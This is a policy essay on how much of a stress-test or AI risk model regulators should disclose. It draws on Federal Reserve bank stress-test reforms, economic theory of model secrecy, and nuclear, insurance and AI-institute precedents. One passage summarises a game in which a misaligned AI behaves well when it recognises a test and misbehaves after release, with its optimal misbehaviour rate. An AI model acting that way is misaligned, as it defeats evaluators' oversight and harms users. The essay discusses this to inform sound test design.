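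According to Bao, the final rules add a second market shock and count whichever shock causes the larger loss. Suppose a bank has made a bet that gains $2 billion if interest rates fall and loses $2 billion if they rise. If the test has only one shock and rates fall in it, the bet makes the bank look $2 billion safer. If rates rise in the second shock, the bet counts against the bank instead. Preparing for both shocks is harder and may require the bank to actually reduce its risk.

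The 2025 proposal included only one shock and asked whether the Board should use more. Shortly before the vote, Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, highlighted two new provisions that came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026). The second shock may have been one of them. If so, it is a counterexample to the fear that public comments only weaken a test.

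Under an older policy, if a bank's data on a group of loans are too unreliable to use, the Board assigns those loans a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of other banks' projections. Banks therefore have little to gain from submitting bad data about their worst loans.

### Why the Board will average two years' results

From 2028, a bank's stress capital buffer will depend on the average of its last two annual stress test results, a change meant to keep capital requirements steady. If a bank's results imply a buffer of 3% every year except the second, when they imply 5%, the average is 4% in the second and third years and 3% in the others.

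| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer from one year's result | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Buffer from a two-year average | 3% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

Averaging reduces the largest yearly change from two percentage points to one. The Board expects its reforms to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements.

Averaging results over two years does almost nothing to discourage gaming. If window dressing improves one year's result by 0.4 percentage points, the bank's capital requirement falls by 0.4 points for one year without averaging, or by 0.2 points for two years with it, so the total saving is the same. Averaging also delays the response to real changes, because when a bank becomes riskier, its requirement rises by only half the full amount in the first year.

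The Board chose 2028 so that both results in the first average would come from models the public had been able to comment on. It also set the threshold for material changes at 0.2 points because of averaging, which halves the effect of a change in one year's result on the buffer. The Board thought that smaller model changes were therefore unlikely to matter. It had considered a threshold of 0.1 points if it did not adopt averaging.

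An AI regulator has much less reason to average results across years. A developer's newest system may be far more capable than last year's, so averaging in the old result could make a dangerous release look acceptable.

### Barr's objections and the Board's answers

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the final rules, worked at the Treasury when the US government first used stress tests in 2009. He had also opposed the proposals in October 2025. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) set out ten objections, several of which the Board had already listed among the drawbacks of its plan.

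His most important objection is that banks will move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate. The new dates do not prevent this. In the loan example above, a bank that expects to lose $16 million while the official model projects $8 million can hold the loans all year and look safer than it is, whatever the date. The Board conceded that banks could adjust their holdings to reduce their capital requirements, and that vulnerabilities could build up where the models do not fully account for risks.

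A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, says that supervisors can "guard against" such shifts "through the regular examination process". Examiners see far more of a bank's business than the public does, so they have a real chance of noticing rapid growth in one kind of loan. But they would have to recognise a risk that the Federal Reserve's own model underestimates. The Board would also have to consult before making any material change to the model.

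Barr also expects more window dressing. Banks could buy temporary hedges (trades that pay out when other holdings lose value) even if they could not maintain them in a real crisis. This is harder to do for trading positions, because the Board will test them on an unpredictable date, than for ordinary loans and securities, which it will test on a known day.

The Board and Barr largely agree that public consultation will slow improvements to the models. The Board expected each material change to take more staff time, and said this could lead it to choose simpler and less controversial methods. It cited the study of OFHEO as an example of what happens when a model becomes outdated. Its proposal reduces the problem by exempting re-estimation and small changes from consultation. Barr doubted that the staff had the resources to publish the models and scenarios, answer comments and run the test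 every year.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve Board decided to keep banks' capital buffers at their existing levels until 2027 because it wanted to wait until it could calculate new requirements from models that took public feedback into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the test was already stagnating. A delay during the first consultation doesn't prove that later ones will cause the same problem, but for a year the requirements will not respond to changes in the banks' risks.

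Barr predicts that banks will hold less capital above the legal requirement once the test becomes more predictable, which would leave them weaker in a crisis. The Board counts the reduced uncertainty as a benefit because it may make banks more willing to lend. Both could be right about how banks will behave, but the extra capital is wasteful only if the test measures risk well.

The Board's analysis of model monoculture is close to Barr's. It accepted that banks may copy the official models, neglect their own risk analysis and move together into risks that the official models miss. It added that copying has some value when it improves a bank's own model. That is a fair point about banks with poor models, but copying doesn't help with the risks that the official models miss.

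Barr also objected to the Board's changes to the models. He calculated that the new loan, market and operational-loss models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Board's figure of 0.29 points is much smaller mainly because a new revenue model offsets most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. The offset may still change because, according to Bao, the Board opened another consultation in September 2026 on how it models income other than interest.

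Barr's last major complaint is that the Board published the models on the same day that it asked whether publishing them was a good idea. The Board had announced in December 2024 that it planned to disclose them, so the release was expected, but commenters could no longer prevent the first disclosure. Barr pointed out that the Board cannot "un-disclose" the models until they change materially.

This exception would matter more for AI. If a regulator replaced its evaluation tasks every few months, the published ones would soon be less useful to developers, but their knowledge of the risk model's structure and any methods they had learned for exploiting it would stay useful for longer. Because a regulator can't take back what it has published, one that is unsure can hold material back and publish it later.

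The Board acknowledged these drawbacks but did not measure them. Barr complained that the Board had not estimated how much gaming would lower capital, although it acknowledged that gaming would increase. A full forecast would have been difficult because no one had observed how banks behave with access to these equations. But the Board had the models and detailed data on the banks' loans, so it could at least have calculated how far a bank could reduce its projected losses by rearranging its portfolio while keeping its risk the same by some independent measure.

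### Separating the test from capital requirements

Barr's alternative is to stop using stress-test results to set capital requirements. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a speech he gave a month before the proposals, Barr defended the test as a vital tool for supervision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025), he wanted to set capital levels separately and fit them more closely to each bank's condition. He compared full disclosure to "handing out" a test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

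Separating test results from capital requirements would give banks less reason to game the tests, because a better score would no longer automatically reduce the capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could also experiment more freely with unusual scenarios. Barr noted that the Federal Reserve already explores several, including high inflation combined with a weak economy and the failure of large financial firms that aren't banks. The legal case for publishing the models would be weaker, since the banks' lawsuit relied on the link between test results and capital requirements.

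Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, took a similar view after the final vote. Bao reports that Appel wanted supervisors to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections. The European evidence gives this idea some support, since it indicates that supervisors' questions can reduce banks' risk-taking, apart from any effect of capital requirements.

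If the test did not set banks' requirements, something else would have to. If supervisors relied on their own judgement, banks could complain about secrecy again and would have even less to check. A fixed percentage for every bank would be easy to understand but would ignore differences in risk. Banks might also take the test less seriously if a bad result had no automatic consequence.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the arrangement Anterola and colleagues prefer, in which a bad result only triggers a closer review. The regulator would need other evidence and a separate standard to block a release.

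### The June 2026 results

The first results after the disclosure looked good for the banks. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a recession in which unemployment reached 10%, share prices fell 58% and commercial property lost 39% of its value. The banks would have lost nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would have fallen from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest fall since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020.

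This is not evidence that disclosure helped banks game the test or made them safer. The Board mostly used the previous year's models, because the revised ones were still out for comment. Projected loan losses increased, but higher interest income more than made up for them. The test also covered 32 banks, up from 22, and used a different hypothetical recession. Economic output fell by 4.6%, compared with 7.8% in the 2025 scenario, although share prices and commercial property prices fell further.

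Capital requirements were also frozen, so a bank could not lower its requirement by improving its score. But the Board did not vote for the freeze until February 2026, and the test used balance sheets from the end of 2025. Banks had seen the proposed scenarios in October, about ten weeks before the balance-sheet date, and the final ones were very similar. The safeguard of using an earlier balance-sheet date was not yet in place, so some banks may have adjusted their holdings because they expected the result to count. The combined results can't show whether they did, but researchers could check whether tested banks sold riskier assets before the end of December and bought them back afterwards.

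Bao reports that the large banks paid shareholders a record amount in dividends and share buybacks after the results. This fits Barr's prediction that more predictable requirements would lead banks to hold less spare capital. But banks also pay out more when profits are high, and because of the freeze, they already knew their buffers would not change before 2027. The 2027 test should be the first in which banks have seen the full models and the results can change their capital requirements.

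## When theory favours secrecy and when it favours disclosure

Until the results of the 2027 test are available, economic theory is the best guide to the effects of publishing a full model. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) asked whether a regulator should show banks its model before testing them. They found that secrecy prevents some gaming but can also deter banks from investments that would benefit society. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the regulator can adjust the pass mark, how much firms differ and how much they fear failing.

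### A bank that knows more than its regulator

The theory has one bank and one regulator. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, whose value in a crisis is ω. The bank knows ω, but the regulator sees only an imperfect estimate of it, s, which represents the output of the regulator's stress-test model.

A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes. A bank that chooses the risky one passes if s is above the pass mark. If it fails, the regulator makes it switch to the safe asset, and the bank also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

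If the regulator reveals s in advance, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it will pass, even if it knows the regulator has overestimated the asset's value. This is gaming. If s is secret, the bank has to estimate its chance of passing, P, and buys the risky asset only if:

P × gain from the risky asset ≥ (1 − P) × cost of failing

Better assets are more likely to produce a good signal, so the bank buys only when the asset's quality, ω, is above some cutoff. Secrecy therefore makes the bank use its own knowledge, which is better than the regulator's. But the bank may reject an asset it knows to be good because it fears that the regulator's model will underestimate it.

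### A worked example

Leitner and Williams (2020), the working-paper version, suggests simple payoffs. The safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and ω, which is less than $1, in a crisis. The chance of a crisis is p. If a crisis comes while the bank holds the risky asset, the bank may be unable to pay its debts or keep lending, which costs society L. Compared with the safe asset, the risky one brings these gains:

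bank's gain: u = 2(1 − p) + pω − 1

society's gain: v = u − pL

Suppose p is 0.1 and L is $8.50. The bank's gain is then 0.8 + 0.1ω, so it always wants the risky asset. Society's gain is 0.1ω − 0.05, which is positive only when ω is above 0.5. Suppose also that failing costs the bank $2, and that the regulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about two thirds of its signals are within 0.2 of the truth.

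With a secret signal and a pass mark of 0.5, an asset with ω = 0.55 has a 60% chance of passing. Buying it would cost the bank $0.29 on average, so the bank doesn't buy it, although society would benefit if it did. The bank needs a chance of passing of about 70%, which it has only when ω is above about 0.60. If the regulator lowers the pass mark to about 0.39, the bank's cutoff for ω falls to 0.50, which is the best level for society.

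Now suppose the regulator reveals the signal and keeps the pass mark at 0.5. A bad asset with ω = 0.3 gets a passing signal about 16% of the time, and whenever it does, the bank buys it.

If every value of ω from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average results are:

| Test | When the bank buys the risky asset | Society's average gain per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Published, pass mark 0.50 | Whenever the signal passes | $1.05 |
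| Secret, pass mark 0.50 | ω above 0.60 | $1.12 |
| Secret, pass mark 0.39 | ω above 0.50 | $1.21 |
| Secret, pass mark 0.36 | ω above 0.46 | $1.22 |
| Regulator knows ω exactly | ω above 0.50 | $1.25 |

The best pass mark here is 0.50 for a published test and 0.36 for a secret one. The lower mark is best for the secret test because it lets through more good assets that the regulator has underestimated, and the few slightly bad purchases it also allows do little harm.

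### When secrecy wins and when it loses

More generally, if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, the best secret test always beats the best published one. If secrecy makes the bank too cautious, the regulator can lower the pass mark enough to correct this.

The result can fail when the regulator can't change the pass mark. Suppose a law fixes it at 0.5 and failing costs the bank $20 instead of $2. Under secrecy, the bank would buy the risky asset only if ω were above about 0.84, and society's average gain would fall to $0.64. Publishing the signal would still give society an average of $1.05. An AI regulator could face this problem if a statute sets its pass mark as a dollar figure.

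Disclosure can also be better than secrecy when firms differ greatly in how cautious they are but face the same pass mark. A mark low enough to reassure cautious firms also encourages reckless ones. In the extreme case, half the banks don't care about failing and the other half fear it so much that they never buy the risky asset. A secret test then gives society at most about $0.53, half as much as a published one. Leitner and Williams prove that disclosure is better in such cases if the regulator's model is accurate enough.

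But firms have to differ a great deal for disclosure to work better than secrecy. Even if failing costs half the banks $2 and the other half $0.10, a twentyfold difference, a secret test with a pass mark of 0.5 gives an average gain of $1.10, compared with $1.05 for a published one. AI developers differ in size, funding and concern for their reputation, but nobody has estimated how much failing a government test would cost each of them.

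Revealing part of the signal can be better than full secrecy or full disclosure, and it helps most when failing the test costs banks little. If failing costs every bank $0.10, a secret pass mark of 0.5 deters purchases only when ω is below about 0.25. To raise that cutoff to 0.50, the regulator would need a pass mark of about 0.75, and would then fail a good asset with ω = 0.7 about 60% of the time. Society's average gain would be $0.81, less than under full disclosure.

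The regulator could instead keep the pass mark at 0.5 and announce an all-clear whenever the signal is above 0.6. A bank that gets no all-clear learns that its signal is probably poor and becomes more careful, so its cutoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. But a bank that gets an all-clear buys the risky asset no matter how bad it knows the asset to be. In this example, the best combination of thresholds improves on the best secret test by less than 1%. The theory proves that partial disclosure can be the best policy, but the improvement may be too small to justify a complicated rule.

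The choice also depends on how accurate the regulator's model is. Leitner and Williams give an example with a fixed pass mark in which disclosure is better if the model is very accurate or very poor, and secrecy is better in between. A regulator with a very accurate model doesn't need the bank's knowledge, while a poor secret model makes failing the test so unpredictable that banks avoid good investments. AI risk estimates are still poor, as the gap between Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts shows. Disclosure would therefore be favoured if a regulator used a model this uncertain with a fixed pass mark.

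### Why firms may converge on one model

This theory covers only one bank, so it can't show what happens when many firms respond to the same test. Keeyoung Rhee and Keshav Dogra studied that problem in *Stress Tests and Model Monoculture* (2024). An earlier draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), explains how testing can make banks more alike even if none of them wants to copy the others.

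In the draft, sound banks choose between projects that pay off in the future the regulator understands and projects that pay off in a different future. Bad banks' projects never pay off. The regulator can recognise sound banks that choose the first kind of project, but can't tell those that choose the second kind from bad banks.

Suppose there are 60 familiar banks, 40 unfamiliar ones and 20 bad ones. Before the regulator publishes its results, investors know that one bank in six is bad. Afterwards they can identify the 60 familiar banks, and they know that one in three of the others is bad. The unfamiliar banks may struggle to borrow, although they are no riskier than before. Banks that expect this will choose familiar projects. If 30 of the 40 switch, two thirds of the banks without a good result are bad, which gives the last ten even more reason to switch. With most banks in familiar projects,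 the whole system depends on the regulator having prepared for the right crisis.

Once banks have chosen their projects, publication can only help, because it lets investors find sound banks. The harm arises earlier, when banks choose projects expecting the results to be published. Dogra and Rhee therefore conclude that the regulator should commit in advance to publishing the results when there are very few or very many bad banks, and to withholding them in between. When there are few bad banks, investors don't hold a missing endorsement much against a bank, and they value the rarer projects. When there are many, no bank could borrow unless the results were published.

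This argument is about publishing results to investors, so it is only indirect evidence about publishing equations. Leitner and Williams suggest a more direct link: if the regulator shows how its model treats sample portfolios, banks may crowd into those portfolios because they can predict the results. Bräuning and Fillat found that tested American banks became more similar to one another, which fits both explanations.

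Publication may also discourage firms from analysing risk themselves. A bank that has to pay to measure its risk will do so if the regulator's model is secret, but not if the model is published and the bank already knows whether it will pass the test. However, Leitner and Williams point out that a bank facing a secret model might spend the money on predicting the test result instead. Publishing the model would at least save that money.

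For AI, the familiar project could be a type of safeguard that gets credit in the reference model, such as a filter on harmful requests, and the unfamiliar project could be a safeguard that the model can't measure. Suppose five developers each have a safeguard with a 10% chance of being broken by a new technique in a given year. If all five use the same safeguard, the chance that all five fail that year is 10%. If they use different safeguards that fail independently, the chance is one in 100,000.

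Yet an attacker may need only one vulnerable system. The chance that at least one of the five fails is 10% with a shared safeguard and 41% with different ones. Using different safeguards therefore makes it less likely that all five fail together, but more likely that an attacker can find one that does. Unlike in banking, it isn't obvious that similar firms make the whole system more dangerous. The case against everyone using the same method is stronger for risk analysis, where a second method can reveal a danger that the first one missed.

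A regulator would also find it hard to tell whether monoculture had developed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that any finding that AI models agree too much depends on how the analyst expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. The same problem would arise with developers' risk estimates, which might agree because the developers all copied the reference model or because they all got the right answer.

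### What the theory means for AI

In AI, the risky asset corresponds to a release under lighter safeguards, such as public access with permissive filters. The safe asset corresponds to a release under stricter safeguards, perhaps only to vetted customers. The developer's private information, ω, is how well the system would withstand misuse, and s is the result of the reference model. A developer that fails the check has to strengthen its safeguards and loses time and sales.

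Suppose a developer's own testers have found a way around its filters that the regulator's tests miss. A developer that knows it will pass has little reason to delay the release, while one that doesn't know may fix the weakness in case the regulator finds it. But uncertainty could also lead a developer with sound safeguards to block useful work, such as helping a hospital find flaws in its software.

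In the theory, "disclosure" means that the firm knows its result in advance. A developer that knows the reference model's equations and parameters but not the test requests doesn't know exactly what the regulator will measure. Publishing only the equations and parameters is therefore closer to partial disclosure, so the theory's argument against full disclosure applies less strongly.

The theory also leaves out two effects that matter for AI. In the theory, the bank can't change the signal, but a developer that has the test requests can train its system to refuse them, so keeping the requests secret is more valuable than the theory implies. The theory also assumes that the regulator's model never improves, so outsiders can't make it more accurate by finding errors. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite work by Ghalme and colleagues (2021)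 and Wang and colleagues (2022) in which transparency can make an algorithm more accurate even though people respond to it strategically. The proof that secrecy is always better therefore holds only in a theory that excludes the main benefit of contestability.

### Whether developers know their own risk

Secrecy is useful because it makes the better-informed party act on what it knows. An AI developer usually knows more than a regulator about its system's training, its test results and its customers' behaviour. But a government may know more about attackers, from intelligence and police reports. Each therefore has part of the knowledge needed to judge how likely an attack is and how well the safeguards would hold.

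*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the official knows more than the firm. In its main example, an auditor knows the right value for an asset. The manager knows only that it is between 1 and 9 and wants to report as high a number as possible. Rejecting a report leaves the auditor worse off, so she accepts any number within 1 of the right value.

If the auditor says nothing, the manager gambles by reporting 8, and she has to reject the report three quarters of the time. If she reveals the exact value, he always reports 1 more than that, which is the most she will tolerate. On a scale where the loss from a rejection is 1, her average loss is 0.83 if she says nothing and 1 if she reveals the exact value. If she says only which of five equal ranges contains the value, the manager always submits an acceptable report and her average loss falls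 to about 0.25.

Matsuno applies the same reasoning to stress tests, where a vague warning could make a bank more careful without revealing how much risk the regulator will accept. An AI regulator that knows of a new kind of attacker could give developers a rough idea of how much stronger their safeguards should be. But the theory assumes that the firm has no private information, and Matsuno finds that such information weakens the regulator's influence. Neither theory fully describes a case in which each side knows something important that the other doesn't.

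Sometimes neither the developer nor the regulator knows the risk. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Suppose the system faces one test, which catches any misbehaviour, and is released only if it passes. If it recognises the test, it can always behave well there and misbehave after release. But a well-designed test is one the system can't distinguish from real use, so the system has to misbehave with the same probability in both. Its best strategy is then to misbehave half the time, which gives it a one-in-four chance of passing the test and then misbehaving in use.

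In this case, publishing details that make the test recognisable would do harm even if the developer were entirely honest. Secrecy could not draw better information out of the developer, because the developer would have none, but it would keep the test meaningful.

The theory also assumes that the regulator gets its signal independently. If it relies on the developer's own figures, the developer can distort the signal. In *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, Zhao studies banks that can manipulate the reports used in their stress tests, and concludes that regulators should disclose more about their models when banks are more inclined to manipulate. This contradicts the common view that dishonest firms call for more secrecy. The work is a conference poster that states its conclusions without proofs, so it is weak support for disclosure, but it suggests that a regulator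 without its own testers shouldn't assume that Leitner and Williams' result applies to it.

### Whether the regulator can keep its word

In the theory, the regulator announces a pass mark and a disclosure policy and then follows them, often with regret. In the worked example, suppose the secret pass mark is 0.36 and the signal is 0.35, so the bank fails. The bank would have chosen the risky asset only if it knew that ω was above about 0.46. Given that, the regulator should expect ω to be about 0.58, so society would gain from letting the asset through. But if the regulator makes an exception, banks will expect more exceptions and become less careful.

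Leitner and Williams show that secrecy is still better than full disclosure if the regulator can't commit to a pass mark. Partial disclosure depends more on commitment. A regulator would always be tempted to withhold an all-clear it had promised, because a worried bank takes fewer risks. Banks that understood this would learn nothing from its silence. The regulator might then have to choose between full secrecy and full disclosure. A regulator that tests every year can build a reputation for keeping to its policy, but an AI regulator would start without one and might assess only a few major releases a year.

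The theory also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, but officials might, for example, favour a national champion or want to avoid blame for blocking a popular product. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public and private decision-makers sometimes serve their own interests, and that a claim that secrecy prevents gaming can hide poor or biased decisions. They conclude that the decision-maker shouldn't be the one to decide what to disclose. Secrecy also makes outsiders rely more on trust in the regulator while giving them less evidence to judge whether it is trustworthy.

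### What happens after a developer fails

In the theory, a failed test does society little harm, because the bank switches to the safe asset and its own loss is a transfer to others. If failure also harms society, secrecy looks less attractive, because firms that can't predict their results fail more often. Leitner and Williams (2017), an earlier version of the paper, found that under some conditions secrecy was then the wrong choice if the bank's own loss from failing was either very high or very low.

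Failing an AI developer on a risk check could easily harm society, because the delay might keep a useful system from doctors, scientists and the people who defend computer networks. Publishing the reference model would reduce this harm by letting developers plan ahead.

The risk may also move elsewhere. Leitner and Williams consider a version in which the failed asset goes to other institutions that monitor it less well but matter less to the financial system, and find that partial disclosure can still be the best policy. For AI, the displaced risk could be larger than the original. Suppose the developer in the small model fails and tightens its safeguards until nothing gets through, but half of its 200 attackers move to a rival whose safeguards let 30% of attempts through. The rival then lets through 30 extra attempts, and expected harm rises from $100 million to $150 million.

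A test that covered both companies would prevent much of this. But if the rival is abroad, or has already released a model that anyone can download and modify, the regulator may be unable to make the rival reduce the risk. Fear of failing can't make a developer more careful after such a release either, so a secret test can influence only decisions made before the release.

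## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

A regulator can set a different level of secrecy for each part of its reference model. It can publish the equations, show some of the numbers only to outside reviewers and keep the test requests to itself. The right level for each part depends on how much outsiders could improve it, how easily developers could use it to game the checks, how much it would help attackers and whether it contains trade secrets.

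### A level of disclosure for each part

Nobody has measured these effects for an AI risk model, so any rating of the parts is a judgement. A reasonable one would be:

| Part | Value of outside review | Ease of gaming | Help to attackers | Trade secrets | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and equations | High | Moderate | Very low | None | Everyone |
| Parameter values shared by all developers | High | Low | Low, with exceptions | Few | Everyone, with only a range where the source is secret |
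| Parameter values for one developer | Moderate | Low | High | Many | That developer and cleared reviewers |
| Scenarios | High | Moderate | Low in outline, high in detail | Few | Everyone for the outline, cleared reviewers for the steps |
| Evaluation tasks | Moderate | High | Moderate to high | Few | Cleared reviewers, and everyone after retirement if harmless |
| Pass marks | High | Moderate | Very low | None | Everyone |
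| Results for each developer | High | Moderate | High until the developer fixes the weakness | Some | Everyone for the verdict, the developer for the details |

Researchers have already published several equations of this kind, so another would teach attackers almost nothing, but it would show developers which definitions they could stretch. In the model by Anterola and colleagues, a release to vetted customers gets a lower risk estimate than a public one, so a developer might count customers as vetted after asking only for a working phone number. But outsiders who can read the definition can also point out the loophole, and the regulator can close it.

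The shared parameter values describe the world outside any one company, so a developer can't easily change them, and outsiders such as insurers may be able to correct them. The values specific to one company need more protection. If a regulator revealed that one developer's safeguards let through 10% of harmful requests and a rival's let through 5%, attackers would know which system to try first.

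Publishing scenarios lets outsiders see which dangers the regulator has forgotten. Attackers learn nothing new from an outline, such as amateurs using an AI model to write ransomware, but they might learn something from the difficulty of each step. Suppose an attack has five steps, four with a 0.9 chance of success and one with a 0.2 chance. The whole attack then has about a 0.13 chance of success. Publishing only that overall figure would reveal little, but publishing the figure for each step would show attackers where they need help.

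Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that can do harm when it spreads. Defenders could also use the same five figures to see which step to make harder. For ordinary cybercrime, defenders probably gain more than attackers, because both sides already know the steps. For biological weapons, only cleared reviewers should see the steps.

Evaluation tasks are the easiest part for developers to game, but outsiders can judge a test without seeing its tasks, from a description of how the regulator chose them, how many there are and how it scores the answers.

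The pass mark is largely a value judgement about how much expected harm to accept, so the public has as good a claim as experts to debate it. Publishing the pass mark may lead a cautious developer to loosen its safeguards until it only just passes. But keeping it secret would make it hard to tell whether the regulator treats companies equally. In Leitner and Williams's theory, the firm knows the pass mark and only the regulator's signal is secret, so a regulator can publish the pass mark and keep most of the benefits of secrecy.

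If the regulator publishes both the shared values and a developer's exact result, anyone can work out what share of attempts gets past that developer's safeguards. The regulator could avoid this by publishing the verdict with a broad range, such as $50 million to $200 million, and giving the exact figure to the developer in private.

### What other bodies disclose

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, has the closest equivalent to a reference model. Each plant's owner estimates the chance of a serious accident, and the NRC checks the estimate with its own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. These models add up how often different combinations of equipment failures and human errors are expected to damage a reactor's core. The NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) reports that about 80%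 of the models' estimates were within a factor of two of the owners'.

In 2016 the NRC considered using plant owners' risk models or results instead of its own SPAR models. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) says a steering committee dropped the option of using the owners' results because it would compromise the NRC's independence. Using the owners' models would have cost an estimated $6.5 million to $16.9 million in the first year, compared with $5.4 million for keeping SPAR. The owners also feared for their trade secrets, which the NRC couldn't guarantee to protect. A regulator that builds its own model has fewer company secrets to protect, which makes publication easier.

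The NRC's disclosure policy dates from 2004. Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, proposed releasing most risk analyses but still withholding "detailed computer models". The staff saw little point in hiding which safety systems matter most, because textbooks and other open sources already listed them. They proposed withholding a plant's current weaknesses, such as important equipment that was out of service, until the information was out of date. An NRC page last reviewed in January 2023 still presents this as the general approach, though the agency revises the examples.

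Deciding what to publish is harder for AI than for nuclear power, as one of Reyes's distinctions shows. The NRC would release an analysis of whether a structure can withstand high winds, but withhold an analysis of whether it can withstand an explosive charge. SPAR is mainly about accidents, so most of it could be published under this rule, but a model of AI misuse is entirely about attacks. If an AI regulator applied the rule literally, it would have to withhold almost everything, including outlines that attackers already know.

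Much of what goes into SPAR is public. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* provides the equipment failure rates that the models use, and the NRC held a public workshop on its methods in 2015. The industry gets more access than the public does, since the quality plan lists plant staff among the models' users and requires the NRC's contractor to log copies released to outside organisations, such as utilities. SPAR's secrecy is therefore meant to stop attackers, which makes it a weak precedent for hiding a model from the firms it checks. Plant operators also have less reason to game the SPAR models, because the NRC considers risk estimates together with other evidence.

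Outsiders can check some of the NRC's conclusions without the software. NIRS's *Atomic Speedometers* (2015) compares the NRC's risk estimates with those of plant owners for the most serious safety violations since 2000. Even in the closest case, at the Oconee plant, the NRC's estimate was twice the owner's. Some of the gap may arise because a violation counts as serious when the NRC's estimate is high, so the comparison tends to leave out cases where the NRC estimated too low. Outsiders would need both models to find out which side was right.

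Florida publishes more of its model. Insurers there justify their rates with commercial hurricane models, whose makers keep their methods secret. In 2006 the state began using its own model to check the insurers' requests. Kevin McCarty, the state's insurance commissioner, said that if people were to pay more, the state must make rate setting "as transparent as possible" (Insurance Journal, 2006).

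FPHLM's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the model's developers make all their methods, assumptions, equations and algorithms available, but withhold the source code "to ensure its integrity". They also compare its results with actual insurance claims, and publish enough detail for readers to notice that the page mentions 66 observations while one of its statistical tests implies 76. In 2025 the model's estimate of statewide losses was the third-highest of six. The developers cite this only to show that their results fall within the range of other models, and rely on the comparisons with insurance claims to argue that the model is accurate.

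Gaming is a smaller problem for Florida because an insurer can't change the path of a storm. Homeowners can respond to the model by strengthening their houses, which lowers the real risk. In Miami, the median premium for a $300,000 masonry home built in 1990 was $21,000 in 2023, or $10,078 with protective improvements. An AI regulator should want developers to respond to its model the same way, but this works only if the factors that lower the score also lower the real risk.

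The Bank of England tests banks' own projections against a common scenario. The Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) sets out the scenario's path for variables such as gas prices and world trade. In slides on the framework, Radia lists each bank's results among the information the Bank discloses, and says that banks get feedback on the qualitative part of the assessment. Gerken says that the Bank's models complement the banks' own and that disclosure improves market discipline. The Bank does not appear to have released its models in full, as the Federal Reserve has. Because banks produce the first estimates, the Bank can use its models to question them without asking every bank to trust a single official equation.

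The UK AI Security Institute is the only one of the four that tests AI. It says it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (AI Safety Institute, 2024, published under its earlier name). It aims to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. For example, it reported that AI models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Readers could see the trend but not the questions, so they couldn't judge whether the questions measured anything dangerous. A later research agenda from the institute omits the details of its work on science with both peaceful and harmful uses.

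| Body | What the public sees | What it restricts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Most risk analyses and average failure rates | Detailed computer models and current plant weaknesses | Attackers could use them |
| Florida | Methods, assumptions, equations and algorithms | Source code | Integrity of the code |
| Bank of England | Scenarios and results for each bank | Feedback to banks, and apparently its full models | Banks use their own models |
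| UK AI Security Institute | Selected results | Details of its methods | Manipulation, security and trade secrets |

It is easier to justify keeping the institute's test requests secret than a future equation or pass mark. The institute also said in 2024 that it was not a regulator and wasn't responsible for companies' release decisions. If a government used the same secret methods to block an AI model, the developer and the public would have a much stronger claim to see them, and in some countries a legal one.

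### Using knowledge that has to stay secret

Some of the best information about dangerous uses of AI is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, knows what a worrying question about bomb design looks like but can't publish a full explanation. In August 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a way to use some of this knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported the announcement.

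According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from its Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones.

Neither side could show the other its real data, because the NNSA's knowledge was secret and Anthropic's users had a right to privacy. Instead, Anthropic invented hundreds of conversations, based on examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

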